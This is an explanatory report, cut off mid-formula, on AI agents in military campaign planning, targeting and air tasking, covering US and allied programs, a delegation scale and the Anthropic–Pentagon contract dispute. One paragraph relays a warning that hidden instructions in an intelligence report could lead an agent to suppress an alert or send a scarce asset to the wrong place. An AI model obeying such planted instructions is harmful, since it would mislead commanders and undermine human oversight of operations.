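# AI Agents in Military Campaign Planning and Headquarters Staff Work

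## How a military headquarters plans and where AI agents fit

A military headquarters turns political direction into orders that ships, aircraft and ground units can carry out. Most of this is office work. Officers read reports, write estimates, compare options, build target lists and divide up scarce forces. Since 2024, defense ministries have bought AI systems to do some of this work. US examples include Thunderforge and Agent Network, two programs that bring AI into planning, and the Maven Smart System, a Palantir-built platform for intelligence, targeting and command. NATO has also adopted Maven.

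Some of these tools only draft text for an officer to rewrite, while others can send instructions to other systems. People disagree about how far the tools have moved from drafting options to carrying out tasks, whether the approvals around them work in practice, and whether they speed up decisions or just move the delay elsewhere. The answers to all three questions depend on how a staff worked before adopting the tools.

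### The operational level and the people who approve

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026) defines the operational level as the level at which commanders and staffs plan, conduct and sustain campaigns to reach strategic objectives within a theater. It lies between the single engagement and national strategy. In the United States, much of this work happens in the combatant commands, which are headquarters responsible for a region or a function, such as European Command, and in the task forces they set up. A joint force commander leads such a force, and subordinate component commanders run its air, land, maritime and special operations forces.

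The staff works in numbered directorates. The J-2 handles intelligence, the J-3 current operations, the J-4 logistics and the J-5 longer-range plans, and a staff judge advocate gives legal advice. Staff officers prepare plans and make recommendations to commanders, who make the decisions but can delegate parts of that authority.

Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the joint force commander makes the main decision on strikes. The commander sets targeting priorities and approves the target list or delegates that approval. If the expected collateral damage exceeds criteria set for the theater, the decision goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

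### From mission analysis to an order

US staffs plan using the Joint Planning Process, which Joint Publication 5-0 describes. It has seven steps: planning initiation, mission analysis, course of action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and writing the plan or order. The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial summary, groups the first two steps under strategic guidance and the next four under concept development.

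Mission analysis is where the staff first produces judgments of its own. Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, a test of how well language models do this step, give a plain account of it. The staff takes the higher headquarters' order, the intelligence picture, the forces available and the commander's first guidance, and it states the problem before anyone proposes a solution. The resulting brief has to cover:

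- the tasks, including those the order implies without naming them (an order to supply a garrison may imply clearing mines from the road)
- the limits, both what the force must do and what it must not do
- facts, and the assumptions the staff needs in order to keep planning
- what the commander still has to find out before deciding
- risks to the mission and to the force
- the mission itself, restated in one sentence.

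According to Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues, a planning team takes a week or more to write a brief, which explains much of the interest in automating the work. They also point out that an error in the brief carries through every later step. If the staff records an unconfirmed report as a fact, later planners have no reason to check it.

A course of action is one possible way to carry out the mission, and planners develop several to compare. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019) applies the same process to air forces and requires each course to specify what action will be taken, why, by whom, when, where and how. Planners then check whether the course would accomplish the mission, whether the forces exist to carry it out, whether the gain justifies the risk, whether it really differs from the other options, and whether it is complete.

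The staff next wargames each course of action in a recorded "what if" session, playing it against the enemy's most likely response and against the most dangerous one. It then scores the courses against criteria it chose beforehand and briefs the air component commander on its recommendation. The commander may choose among several alternatives or directly approve the one the staff prefers, depending on how closely he or she has followed the work. This was already true before headquarters began using language models. The air component's choice then goes to the joint force commander for approval, and the staff develops it into a plan or order, matching forces to transport, bases, supplies and dates.

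NATO's sequence is nearly the same. One difference is that NATO validates and compares courses of action together, after the wargame, whereas US air planners check validity while still developing them. The 2026 edition also includes risk management in every planning stage.

### The joint targeting cycle

Targeting means selecting and ranking targets and choosing a response to each. US doctrine defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a commander is considering for action, lethal or not. NATO's definition is broader and covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use a capability to create an effect. The United States has entered a reservation on this point and keeps the right to follow its own doctrine in coalition targeting.

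The cycle has six phases, which can overlap. The commander first issues objectives and guidance. Target development follows and produces most of the paperwork. Analysts study a whole system, such as an air defense network with its radars, missile sites and communications, and work out which parts matter and how quickly the enemy could repair them. Each potential target gets an electronic folder containing intelligence, legal and planning information and, later, the exact aimpoints.

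There are two checks before a target is added to an approved list. In vetting, intelligence agencies comment on targets that the staff may have misidentified or that may also serve civilians. Vetting is optional, and an agency's doubts do not bind the commander. Validation checks whether the target fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. A target that passes goes onto the joint target list or, if attacks on it are subject to conditions, the restricted target list. A separate no-strike list covers protected places such as hospitals, schools and embassies.

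Components then nominate targets for a given period, and the staff merges the nominations into one prioritized list. A cut line on the list marks roughly where the available aircraft and weapons will run out.

In the third phase, specialists calculate how many weapons of which type would produce the desired effect, and trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. Computers already do much of the arithmetic, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff do not allow a decision on a strike that may harm civilians to be made "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process." In the fourth phase, the joint force commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list, and the components assign forces. In the fifth, units plan and fly the missions. In the sixth, the staff assesses the damage and considers whether to attack again.

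All this describes deliberate targeting. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up, or become available, during the current day's operations. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The general standards for intelligence stay the same, but the target's folder may contain less detail at the time of attack. When a single aircraft can both detect and attack a target, the attack may need very little coordination or approval.

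The 2018 doctrine has an appendix on automation, written before large language models came into staff use. The Joint Chiefs of Staff classify automation as decision support and urge commanders to automate the steps of the cycle where they can, while noting that no single tool covered the whole process. Their warning about automated data feeds is still relevant. A system that takes weather data directly from another machine may pass it to a targeting officer who does not know the data's weaknesses or whether a forecaster has reviewed it. The officer could then accept a risk based on expired information.

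### The air tasking cycle

Unlike the targeting cycle, which has no fixed length, the air tasking cycle runs on a timetable because crews, tankers and the other services need the next day's plan in advance. Its main product is the air tasking order, the daily document that assigns aircraft to missions, normally for 24 hours. The air operations center, the headquarters that plans and directs the air campaign, produces the order. According to the U.S. Air Force's *The Tasking Cycle*, most airpower planning passes from the operational level to the tactical level through this cycle.

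The Joint Chiefs of Staff call a 72-hour period from first guidance to the start of flying "fairly standard," and centers may plan up to 96 hours ahead.

| Stage | What the staff does | Product, and who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Objectives, effects and guidance | Reviews results and proposes how to divide the air effort among priorities | The joint force commander decides the division; the air component commander issues a daily directive |
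| 2. Target development | Matches nominated targets to the directive and ranks them | Prioritized target list; the joint force commander or a delegate approves |
| 3. Weaponeering and allocation | Chooses weapons and aimpoints; pairs aircraft with targets, tankers and escorts | Master air attack plan; the air component commander approves |
| 4. Production and dissemination | Writes out the missions, airspace rules and special instructions | The air tasking order goes to the units |
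| 5. Execution | Monitors the missions and handles changes | The air component commander may redirect aircraft placed at the command's disposal |
| 6. Assessment | Measures results against tasks and objectives | Recommendations for the next directive |

The cycles overlap, so a center usually works on at least five orders at once. It is assessing yesterday's, carrying out today's, writing tomorrow's, choosing targets and aircraft for the day after, and discussing guidance for the day after that. A change in one can disrupt the others, because a tanker or missile used on Tuesday may be unavailable on Wednesday.

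### AI agents and the delegation scale

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over several steps and can call other software to act. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a short Defense Department review, Friar and Payne (2025) stress independence, describing agents that analyze data, make decisions and act "with minimal human intervention." For staff work, access to other software is probably a more useful test than independence, because it determines what a mistake can affect.

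Three older kinds of tool are easy to confuse with agents. A plain chatbot answers a question with text and leaves the user to act on it. An optimizer takes a precisely stated problem, such as covering 40 missions with 12 tankers at the lowest fuel cost, and searches for the best assignment. It cannot detect errors in how the problem was stated. An image-recognition model labels a picture and gives each label a confidence score ("truck, 0.87"). An agent may use all three. If asked to find a safe supply route, it could query a road database, run the recognition model on this morning's imagery, pass the results to an optimizer, write up the answer and, with the right permissions, send the movement request.

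*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) proposes a design that would fit such parts into a whole planning process. The South Korean researchers divide planning into mission analysis and the development, analysis and choice of courses of action, and they look for AI methods to suit each. For example, a language model would read the operation plan during mission analysis, and different levels of command would use different wargaming models. The researchers note that little public evidence exists on how complete systems of this kind perform.

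The word "agent" alone does not tell an officer how much the software may do. Five steps of delegation do:

| Step | What the software does | Staff example |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve | Finds existing information | Lists the latest fuel stocks at every airfield in the theater |
| Draft | Produces a first version for a person to edit | Writes tomorrow's intelligence summary |
| Recommend | Ranks options or proposes one | Advises which of three ports should receive a shipment |
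| Execute after approval | Acts once a person has approved that particular action | Sends a tasking to a drone unit after the collection manager approves it |
| Execute under standing permission | Acts within limits a person set earlier, with no new approval each time | Reorders spare parts whenever stocks fall below a set level |

An agent's step depends on the task, so the same agent may be on one step when it drafts a target nomination and on another when it reorders tires on its own. On the first three steps, an agent works as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person formally makes. On the fourth, a person still decides, but the software's action has effects outside the document.

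In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank set out a better-known scale of ten levels, from a human doing everything to a computer acting without regard to the human. Their level four, where the computer suggests one option, corresponds to "recommend," and level five, where it carries out that option if the person approves, corresponds to "execute after approval." At level six the person has a limited time to veto before the computer acts. This belongs with standing permission, because the computer will act even if the officer is away from the desk. Retrieving and drafting have only loose counterparts, since Sheridan and Verplank were ranking ways of choosing an action, and much staff work is preparing material that somebody else will use to choose.

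### A supply convoy under air cover

In a hypothetical case, a brigade will run out of artillery ammunition in five days. The nearest depot is 200 kilometers away, along a road where enemy rockets have already hit trucks.

The first job is to establish what the brigade needs. An agent at the land component's headquarters could retrieve the brigade's rate of fire, the depot's stocks and the weight limits of the bridges, then draft a supply estimate. A logistics officer has to sign the estimate and should worry most about the dates of the data, because if the agent has treated a two-day-old stock report as current, every later calculation will contain the error.

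A small version of the planning process comes next. The agent could draft the implied tasks, such as clearing mines and placing recovery vehicles along the route, and then three courses of action: one large convoy at night, two smaller ones by day, or an airlift for the most urgent pallets with trucks for the rest. An optimizer can work out the loads, and a simulation can test each option against an ambush. The software might recommend the night convoy, but the land component commander, or an officer with delegated authority, makes the choice. If they chose the airlift, a movement center or the theater's operations and logistics staffs would also have to validate the request.

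The convoy now needs aircraft. The agent could fill in the air support request and, once the responsible officer approves, send it to the air operations center. That would put the agent at the fourth step of the scale. At the center, the request competes with others under the division of air effort that the joint force commander has approved. Each component normally reports its spare sorties and unmet needs at least 36 hours before the order takes effect. The brigade has five days, so it can easily meet that deadline. A request that arrives a day before the convoy leaves has to go in as a late change, even if the agent writes it in two minutes instead of two hours.

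Meanwhile, an image-recognition model flags a possible rocket launcher in a farm building beside the road. An agent could collect the imagery, check the location against the no-strike list and draft the target nomination. After that, human approvals matter most. Analysts must confirm what the object is, a validation board must find it a lawful target within the commander's guidance, and certified staff must estimate the collateral damage. A lawyer advises, and the joint force commander or a delegate approves the target list that includes it. If a school stands next to the farm and the damage estimate exceeds the theater's criteria, the decision goes to Washington.

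At the air operations center, an optimizer might propose two fighters to cover the road from 23:00 to 03:00, with a tanker to refuel them. The air component commander approves the master air attack plan. After that, software could write the missions into the air tasking order and distribute it.

Then a truck breaks down and the convoy runs 90 minutes late. The fighters have to stay longer, so the tanker has to come later. An agent with standing permission could move the refueling time by up to two hours and notify the crews without anyone approving that particular change, because the commander had already approved the limits. People already work under a similar arrangement. The Joint Chiefs of Staff allow the air component commander to let mission commanders in ground or airborne control posts redirect sorties to higher-priority targets, as long as the air operations center is told of every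 change. If the fighter crews spot a second launcher, dynamic targeting begins, and a person with engagement authority has to decide on the attack with far less time and less information than for the first one.

By morning the ammunition has arrived, and an agent could turn the crews' reports into a draft damage assessment for the supported command to approve. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's description of targeting automation, approved reports can then go out in a machine-readable format that automatically updates the databases and, through them, the target folders. If the draft wrongly lists the first launcher as destroyed and the officer misses the error, the next day's planners will have no reason to look for it.

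## What contracts and official documents allow the systems to do

The public record on these systems consists mostly of announcements, a strategy memo, testimony to Congress and contractors' brochures. These are better evidence of what officials wanted to buy than of what an agent may do on a particular headquarters' network today. On the delegation scale, the main US planning tools retrieve, draft and recommend. The documents are vague about what actions, if any, the software may take itself.

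### Thunderforge

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, announced Thunderforge in March 2025. It gave the prototype contract to Scale AI, a company that prepares data for training AI models and builds applications that use them. According to DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming*, the first versions would go to Indo-Pacific Command (now Pacific Command) and European Command, whose staffs would use them for campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation and strategic assessment. If the system met expectations, the other combatant commands would get it too.

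In its 2024 solicitation, the unit asked for software that summarizes large volumes of planning material, finds patterns in it, drafts operations plans and orders, and automatically wargames courses of action to compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Drafting a plan belongs on the second step of the scale, and comparing courses of action comes close to the third. DefenseScoop's account of the solicitation includes no request for software that sends orders to units.

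For Thunderforge, Scale AI brought in Anduril, a defense technology company, which contributed its data-sharing platform, Lattice, and Microsoft, which supplied language models alongside Scale AI's own. The project is attractive, according to Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans*, because the facts a planner needs, such as bridge load limits or spare-parts stocks, sit in old systems that do not work together. Officers can spend hundreds of hours collecting them before any analysis starts. Thunderforge would handle classified information at several levels, and Scale AI promised that the tools would work "always under human oversight." The March announcements did not give the contract's value.

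Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes the design in more detail. In the first layer, a planner types a question in ordinary language. In the second, agents pass the request to the right servers and combine the replies. The third holds validated simulation models. SAFE-SiM, a model from the Pentagon research agency DARPA, was one of the first to be connected. It runs faster than real time and covers operations from the seabed to space. Without agents, specialists have to load the data, run such models and interpret the output, which can take days. Scale AI reports that staffs in a crisis often drop this modeling first. It expects agents to cut the time for testing a course of action from weeks or months to hours or days.

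The agents can also read the results of one simulation and start another with different variables, without a new approval each time. The effects stay inside the simulator, so the risk is less direct. If the agents tried 5,000 variations and showed the planner six, the planner would not know which assumptions had eliminated the rest.

Scale AI emphasizes different tasks than the solicitation does. The company writes that language models could already easily produce staff estimates and warning orders, so Thunderforge concentrates on work that takes more judgment, especially developing courses of action. It says that plans that update themselves from live sensor data are "not yet a capability."

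Thunderforge's current status is harder to establish than its design, because most of the evidence that it has moved past testing comes from Scale AI, the firm that sells it. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reported that the Pacific headquarters would use its Thunderforge work in the second half of the 2025 Pacific Sentry exercise, in which staffs face a simulated enemy. In January 2026 Scale AI said testing was under way at both commands. By October *Media Monitor* (2026), a news digest, was calling the technology "deployed" at both, but the item promotes a Scale AI e-book, apparently the one the company advertised as *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*.

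Scale AI was also building a second product, Agentic Alerting, which has a similar technical base but ranks higher on the delegation scale. Its agents monitor radar, acoustic and other feeds for anomalies. When an agent finds one, it can point other sensors at the same spot, such as a drone's camera, before any person has looked. Scale AI wants to move people from being "in the loop," where they approve each action, to being "on the loop," where they supervise. On the delegation scale, that is execution under standing permission. Both arrangements are consistent with a promise of human oversight, so a buyer cannot tell from that promise which one a system uses.

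### The AI Acceleration Strategy and Agent Network

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy memo for the Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself. It launched seven "pace-setting projects," including Agent Network, which is for "AI-enabled battle management and decision support, from campaign planning to kill chain execution." A kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to attacking it. Because the project's stated job is support, "kill chain execution" need not mean that software may carry out attacks. The software could recommend an aircraft, for example, while a person gives the order.

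The memo mainly pressures decision-makers to adopt AI faster and does not list the actions an agent may take. Hegseth wants the newest models in use within 30 days of their public release, along with monthly reports on how quickly the projects deploy. Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. He also wrote that the department must treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment," meaning models that do not fully do what people intend. A new board can waive requirements, but not those set by statute. Courtney notes in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that Congress set binding rules in the 2026 defense authorization act.

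The Department of War launched Agent Network in June 2026 with Pacific, Southern and European Commands. In the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, officials describe agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds." They add that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. The system is built on Palantir's command-and-control software and on agent-coordination software from Lumbra, a newer firm.

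According to this description, Agent Network retrieves and recommends. The seconds refer to the time it takes to present options to a commander, excluding any vetting, legal advice or collateral damage estimate that an option may still need.

The Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the project, became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026. Its mission and existing programs stay the same, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

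European Command has another project with the same office, but much less about it is public. Cameron Stanley, who heads the AI office, told a House subcommittee in May about an "Agentic Warfighting CCMD initiative" (CCMD stands for combatant command) that would use AI for "enhanced decision-making and process automation" (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He called it a "next step" after the shared digital environments that his staff and European Command had already built. One of these, the Decision Advantage Environment, turns Maven into a command-and-control system for the whole headquarters and replaces its older shared map of the situation. Agents in such an environment could reach every directorate's data at once. Stanley did not specify which processes would be automated, and "process automation" could mean anything from filling in a form to issuing a tasking.

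His office is paying for work in the Pacific on a Joint Sustainment Decision Tool, which he described as an AI "decision layer" for supply and risk.

### Programs in other countries

NATO's tools overlap with American ones. In March 2025 the alliance bought its own version of Maven from Palantir for Allied Command Operations, which runs NATO's military operations. NATO and the European Union also work with European Command in Sky Blue, another of the environments Stanley listed, to coordinate security assistance and training for Ukraine. NATO and US headquarters can still follow different targeting doctrine, so what they permit the same software to do may differ.

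Britain and France have put more of their public effort into data and connections. In its Strategic Defence Review of June 2025, the British government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web," due in 2027, that would link sensors, decision-makers and weapons. The network could carry orders from an AI agent as easily as from an officer, so the rules for its use will matter more than its technical design. In 2022 the French procurement agency hired Athea, a joint venture of Thales and Atos, to deliver Artemis.IA, a platform that searches and analyzes very large amounts of military data but is mainly a retrieval tool.

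Scale AI writes that Chinese developers are well advanced on a "command brain" for battle planning, and that models such as DeepSeek's support experiments in wargaming, logistics and intelligence analysis, but it concedes that many Chinese systems are immature and hard to integrate. The company has a commercial interest in presenting the race as close, because it uses the Chinese threat to argue for faster American purchases. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, is more cautious. It draws on dozens of Chinese-language journal articles, in which Chinese defense experts list poor data, fragile networks and weak testing among the obstacles. Both accounts cover ambitions and difficulties, but neither establishes what a Chinese staff officer must approve before such software acts.

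### Sensors, orders and other gaps in the wording

The US documents support the following placements on the delegation scale.

| System | Described functions | Highest step supported | Left undefined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Drafts plans, runs simulations, compares courses of action | Recommend | Whether it may send out a finished order |
| Agentic Alerting | Detects anomalies and redirects sensors | Execute under standing permission | Which sensors, and who sets the limits |
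| Agent Network | Scans systems and presents options | Recommend | Tasking sensors; sending orders after approval |
| European Command's agentic initiative | "Process automation" | Unclear | Which processes, and with whose approval |

The official sentence on Agent Network rules out selecting targets and striking them, but an attack involves many other acts. Suppose an agent notices a possible missile launcher in a satellite image that is three hours old. To offer the commander a useful option, it needs newer imagery, so a person or a system has to move a drone. The official sentence doesn't rule out moving the drone, even though doing so takes it away from whatever it was watching and may reveal to the enemy what the headquarters is interested in.

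Next the agent presents three options and an officer approves one. Either the officer or the agent then sends the order. If the agent may send it, Agent Network is at the fourth step of the scale, which would not contradict the official description. The technology is unlikely to prevent the agent from sending orders. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from a Washington think tank, describes how a Maven user can already pick a detected target, compare the available aircraft and order the strike from one interface. Agent Network builds on software from the same company as Maven.

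The word "select" is also ambiguous. An agent that searches thousands of detections and shows a commander three of them has made a selection of some kind, even if the commander makes the final choice.

The department's broader assurance that commanders remain in charge of every decision does not necessarily close these gaps, because a commander can be in charge of a decision by having set limits in advance. Air component commanders already do this when they let mission commanders redirect sorties. The assurance would be more informative if the department named the actions that need a new approval each time.

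Scale AI treats the same boundary as a security problem. It warns that once agents can query systems, task sensors or draft orders, an enemy who manipulates an agent can affect operations, whereas previously the result would have been a bad analysis. A report containing hidden instructions might lead an agent to suppress an alert or send a scarce asset to the wrong place. The company recommends giving each agent only the permissions it needs and putting "action gates" in front of its tools.

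Headquarters would also have to know what permissions each agent has. In Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, an anonymous defense intelligence security official from outside the program says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. This is one official's view, but the same official was enthusiastic about letting staff build their own agents.

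### The dispute over "any lawful use"

A supplier can also limit an agent through its terms of use. In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, went to court over such terms. Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified networks, and CSIS reports that Claude ran Maven's language features. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. When the two sides renegotiated their July 2025 contract, the Pentagon asked the company to drop both limits and accept "any lawful use," but Anthropic refused. In his January memo, Hegseth had told officials to write that phrase into all contracts for AI services within 180 days, or by early July.

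Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The government's main reason was that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company," as the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, put it in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, objected to a supplier embedding itself in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations."

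The two limits would have affected little of the staff work described for Thunderforge and Agent Network, because drafting a plan or ranking courses of action involves neither mass surveillance nor an autonomous weapon. But if an agent passed an approved strike to a drone that then found its own target, a commander and a supplier could disagree in the middle of an operation about whether the weapon was "fully" autonomous. The government's worry therefore has some basis, although a clearer definition in the contract might also have addressed it.

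*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) lists the steps President Trump and Hegseth then took on 27 February and 3 March, which went well beyond changing supplier. They designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and banned defense contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Operation Epic Fury began on 28 February, and Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that Central Command used Claude through Maven in that campaign.

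Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, and the courts disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin wrote in the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling* that everyone accepted the department could stop using Claude and look for a supplier that allows all lawful uses. On 27 August she ruled that the government had broken the law by going further, and that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. She called the government's supporting record "slim." Popular AI (2026) points out in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* that her order still lets the department choose another provider.

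The appeals court in Washington sided with the government by two votes to one on 25 September, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. In the majority opinion, Judge Gregory Katsas found that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform authorized tasks, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). He also took seriously Hegseth's warning that a heavily restricted model could shut down during an operation. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The judges cited the technology's unpredictability as a reason to let the Pentagon distrust Anthropic, which had itself cited it as a reason to keep its models out of autonomous weapons.

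The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep removing Claude from its systems and to bar contractors from using it in defense work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. He cited three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

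By about May 2026, three other companies, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google, had agreed to provide the Pentagon with their technology on classified networks, according to CSIS, though it was unclear which of their models Maven would use. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had been "single-threaded" on one company and could not simply switch to a replacement, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work.

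A contract that allows "any lawful use" sets no limits of its own, beyond the law, on how a headquarters uses an agent. Whether the agent may redirect a drone or transmit an approved order then depends on the law, the commander's settings and department policy, such as Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapons. Hegseth can revise that policy, and in the January memo he told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy.

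## Whether faster staff work shortens the whole decision cycle in theory

Agent Network may give a commander options within seconds, but checking them, approving one and finding the forces to carry it out still take time. Supporters of AI planning expect the total time from new information to action to fall. Skeptics expect that speeding up one step will only move the delay to another, such as approval or supply.

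### Deciding faster than the enemy

The argument for speed usually starts from the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The side that completes the loop sooner acts on fresher information, while its enemy keeps responding to a situation that has already changed. In Small Wars Journal's *Decision Dominance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025), the retired Army planner John Herrman uses France in 1940 as his example. The Germans used radio to coordinate tanks, infantry and aircraft at a pace that the French, who relied on slow couriers, could not match. Herrman, who co-founded a company that sells planning software and so has an interest in the conclusion, expects AI agents to give a similar advantage. He also stresses, however, that the Germans had rewritten their doctrine to make use of the radio.

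Even a small time saving can matter, because the enemy's movements can set the deadline. If a crew moves its missile launcher every nine hours, a headquarters that needs ten hours from detection to strike has no chance of hitting it before it moves, while one that needs eight has some chance if it detects the launcher within an hour of its arrival.

### The CSIS staff models

In the CSIS report *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) argue that headquarters will have to reorganize to get this speed. Today's numbered directorates descend from the French staff system of Napoleon's time, and work passes slowly from one to the next. The report proposes three replacements, each based on a sociologist's theory.

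The Networked Staff, inspired by Bruno Latour, keeps the familiar staff sections but makes them smaller and gives each an agent. The intelligence agent might predict an enemy route and pass it to the fires agent, which checks munitions stocks and drafts a plan of attack. Officers review the agents' conclusions before the commander sees them. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that this review could slow the flow of data.

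The Relational Staff, which draws on Harrison White's work, has fewer people. Several clusters of agents each run a complete planning cycle and offer competing plans. One might propose an area defense and another a spoiling attack. A human "switcher," probably the commander, compares the plans. The switcher can become overloaded, and an enemy who knows how much depends on that person may try to kill or blackmail them.

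The Adaptive Staff model, which draws on Andrew Abbott's work, organizes people around planning, execution and assessment instead of directorates. A small team works with a planning agent, and operations agents keep correcting the plan as supplies, readiness and enemy movements change. Decisions may stall while the agents wait for the next update.

To compare the designs, the CSIS team assembled more than 200 texts on the three theorists, staff history, and US and Chinese doctrine, using a Scale AI platform. It gave the same prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which described how each staff would cope with three kinds of Chinese campaign and then scored it. Three workshops of about ten experienced officers each discussed the output. The average scores were:

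| Staff | Blockade | Firepower strike | Landing | Reported overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networked | 3.37 | 4.10 | 3.30 | 3.59 |
| Relational | 3.60 | 3.50 | 4.60 | 3.90 |
| Adaptive | 4.07 | 4.40 | 4.23 | 4.39 |

The overall score for the Adaptive Staff looks like an error, because its three scenario scores average 4.23. With that average, the Adaptive Staff would still rank first, but by a smaller margin, and the Relational Staff clearly won the landing scenario.

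None of this is strong evidence about speed. The statistically significant differences show only that the language models ranked some descriptions above others fairly consistently. Jensen and Strohmeyer list as a key finding that smaller staffs "consistently generated more viable options faster" than existing ones, yet their published method includes no timed comparison with an existing staff. They call the results "only illustrative." According to the CSIS summary page, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, the Pentagon's AI office paid for the study, and Strohmeyer works for Scale AI. The study supports their main recommendation, several years of experiments with competing staff designs, better than it supports the ranking.

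### Prediction, judgment and extra work

The argument that faster staff work shifts the bottleneck elsewhere draws on economics. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether the object in a photograph is a truck or a launcher. Judgment means deciding what outcomes are worth, such as whether destroying the launcher justifies the risk to the farm beside it. Machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the demand for good data and judgment, just as a lower price for bread raises the demand for butter. In passages reprinted by the website OODA Loop, Goldfarb and Lindsay call the overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate."

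*Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) had already looked for this pattern in military history. Guided weapons let smaller forces hit exact targets, but headquarters grew because someone had to find those targets and coordinate the attacks. The paper expects AI to add to coordination work again, as faster operations bring more units, agencies and allies into contact.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument allows for full automation where a commander can specify in advance what to do in every case. One judgment can then cover thousands of cases, as with standing permission. They expect this mostly in logistics and administration, where data are plentiful and goals are clear. In intelligence and planning, where data are also plentiful but judgments are difficult, they expect people to put a lot of effort into guiding and checking the software. Automation could therefore make reordering spare parts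 much faster without doing the same for writing a theater campaign plan.

Automation also creates work. Lindsay (2023), in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, argues that armed forces have to standardize their procedures before they can automate them, and that this may create more administration than they can manage. He cites the computer scientist David Parnas, who observed in the 1980s that programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter to fix software.

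*Digital Targeting* (King, 2024) describes how the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped Ukraine find Russian targets in 2022. To use AI, the corps's commanders hired a civilian chief technology officer and set up a data cell, but they still depended on Palantir to develop the targeting software. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, reports that the corps did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. A full comparison would also have to count the people who prepared the data and maintained the software that those 20 used.

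At the launch of his book *AI, Automation, and War*, King said that AI lets armed forces plan and target faster, and that civilian technicians have moved into headquarters to make it work, the University of Exeter reports. The book draws on 123 interviews with insiders in the United States, Britain and Israel, according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). A headquarters could save time with AI and still need more labor.

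Simona Soare, a panelist at the launch, thought AI might soon filter information so heavily that it shaped the commander's own thinking. An article for CSIS's nuclear network makes a related objection to Goldfarb and Lindsay, that the line between machine prediction and human judgment blurs in practice. An agent that narrows the options is already doing some of the judging. The cycle might then get shorter, but only because people had given up part of the decision, perhaps without noticing.

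When drafting takes little effort, a staff may also produce too many drafts. Denzel (2026), in *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, writes that "the willingness to say no" has replaced time as the scarcest resource in a headquarters. Two simple models show how much time a faster step can save and how extra drafts can use up that saving.

### Speeding up one step

Suppose a planning cycle takes a total time T, and a tool makes a share p of it s times faster. The new total is:

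T(1 − p + p/s)

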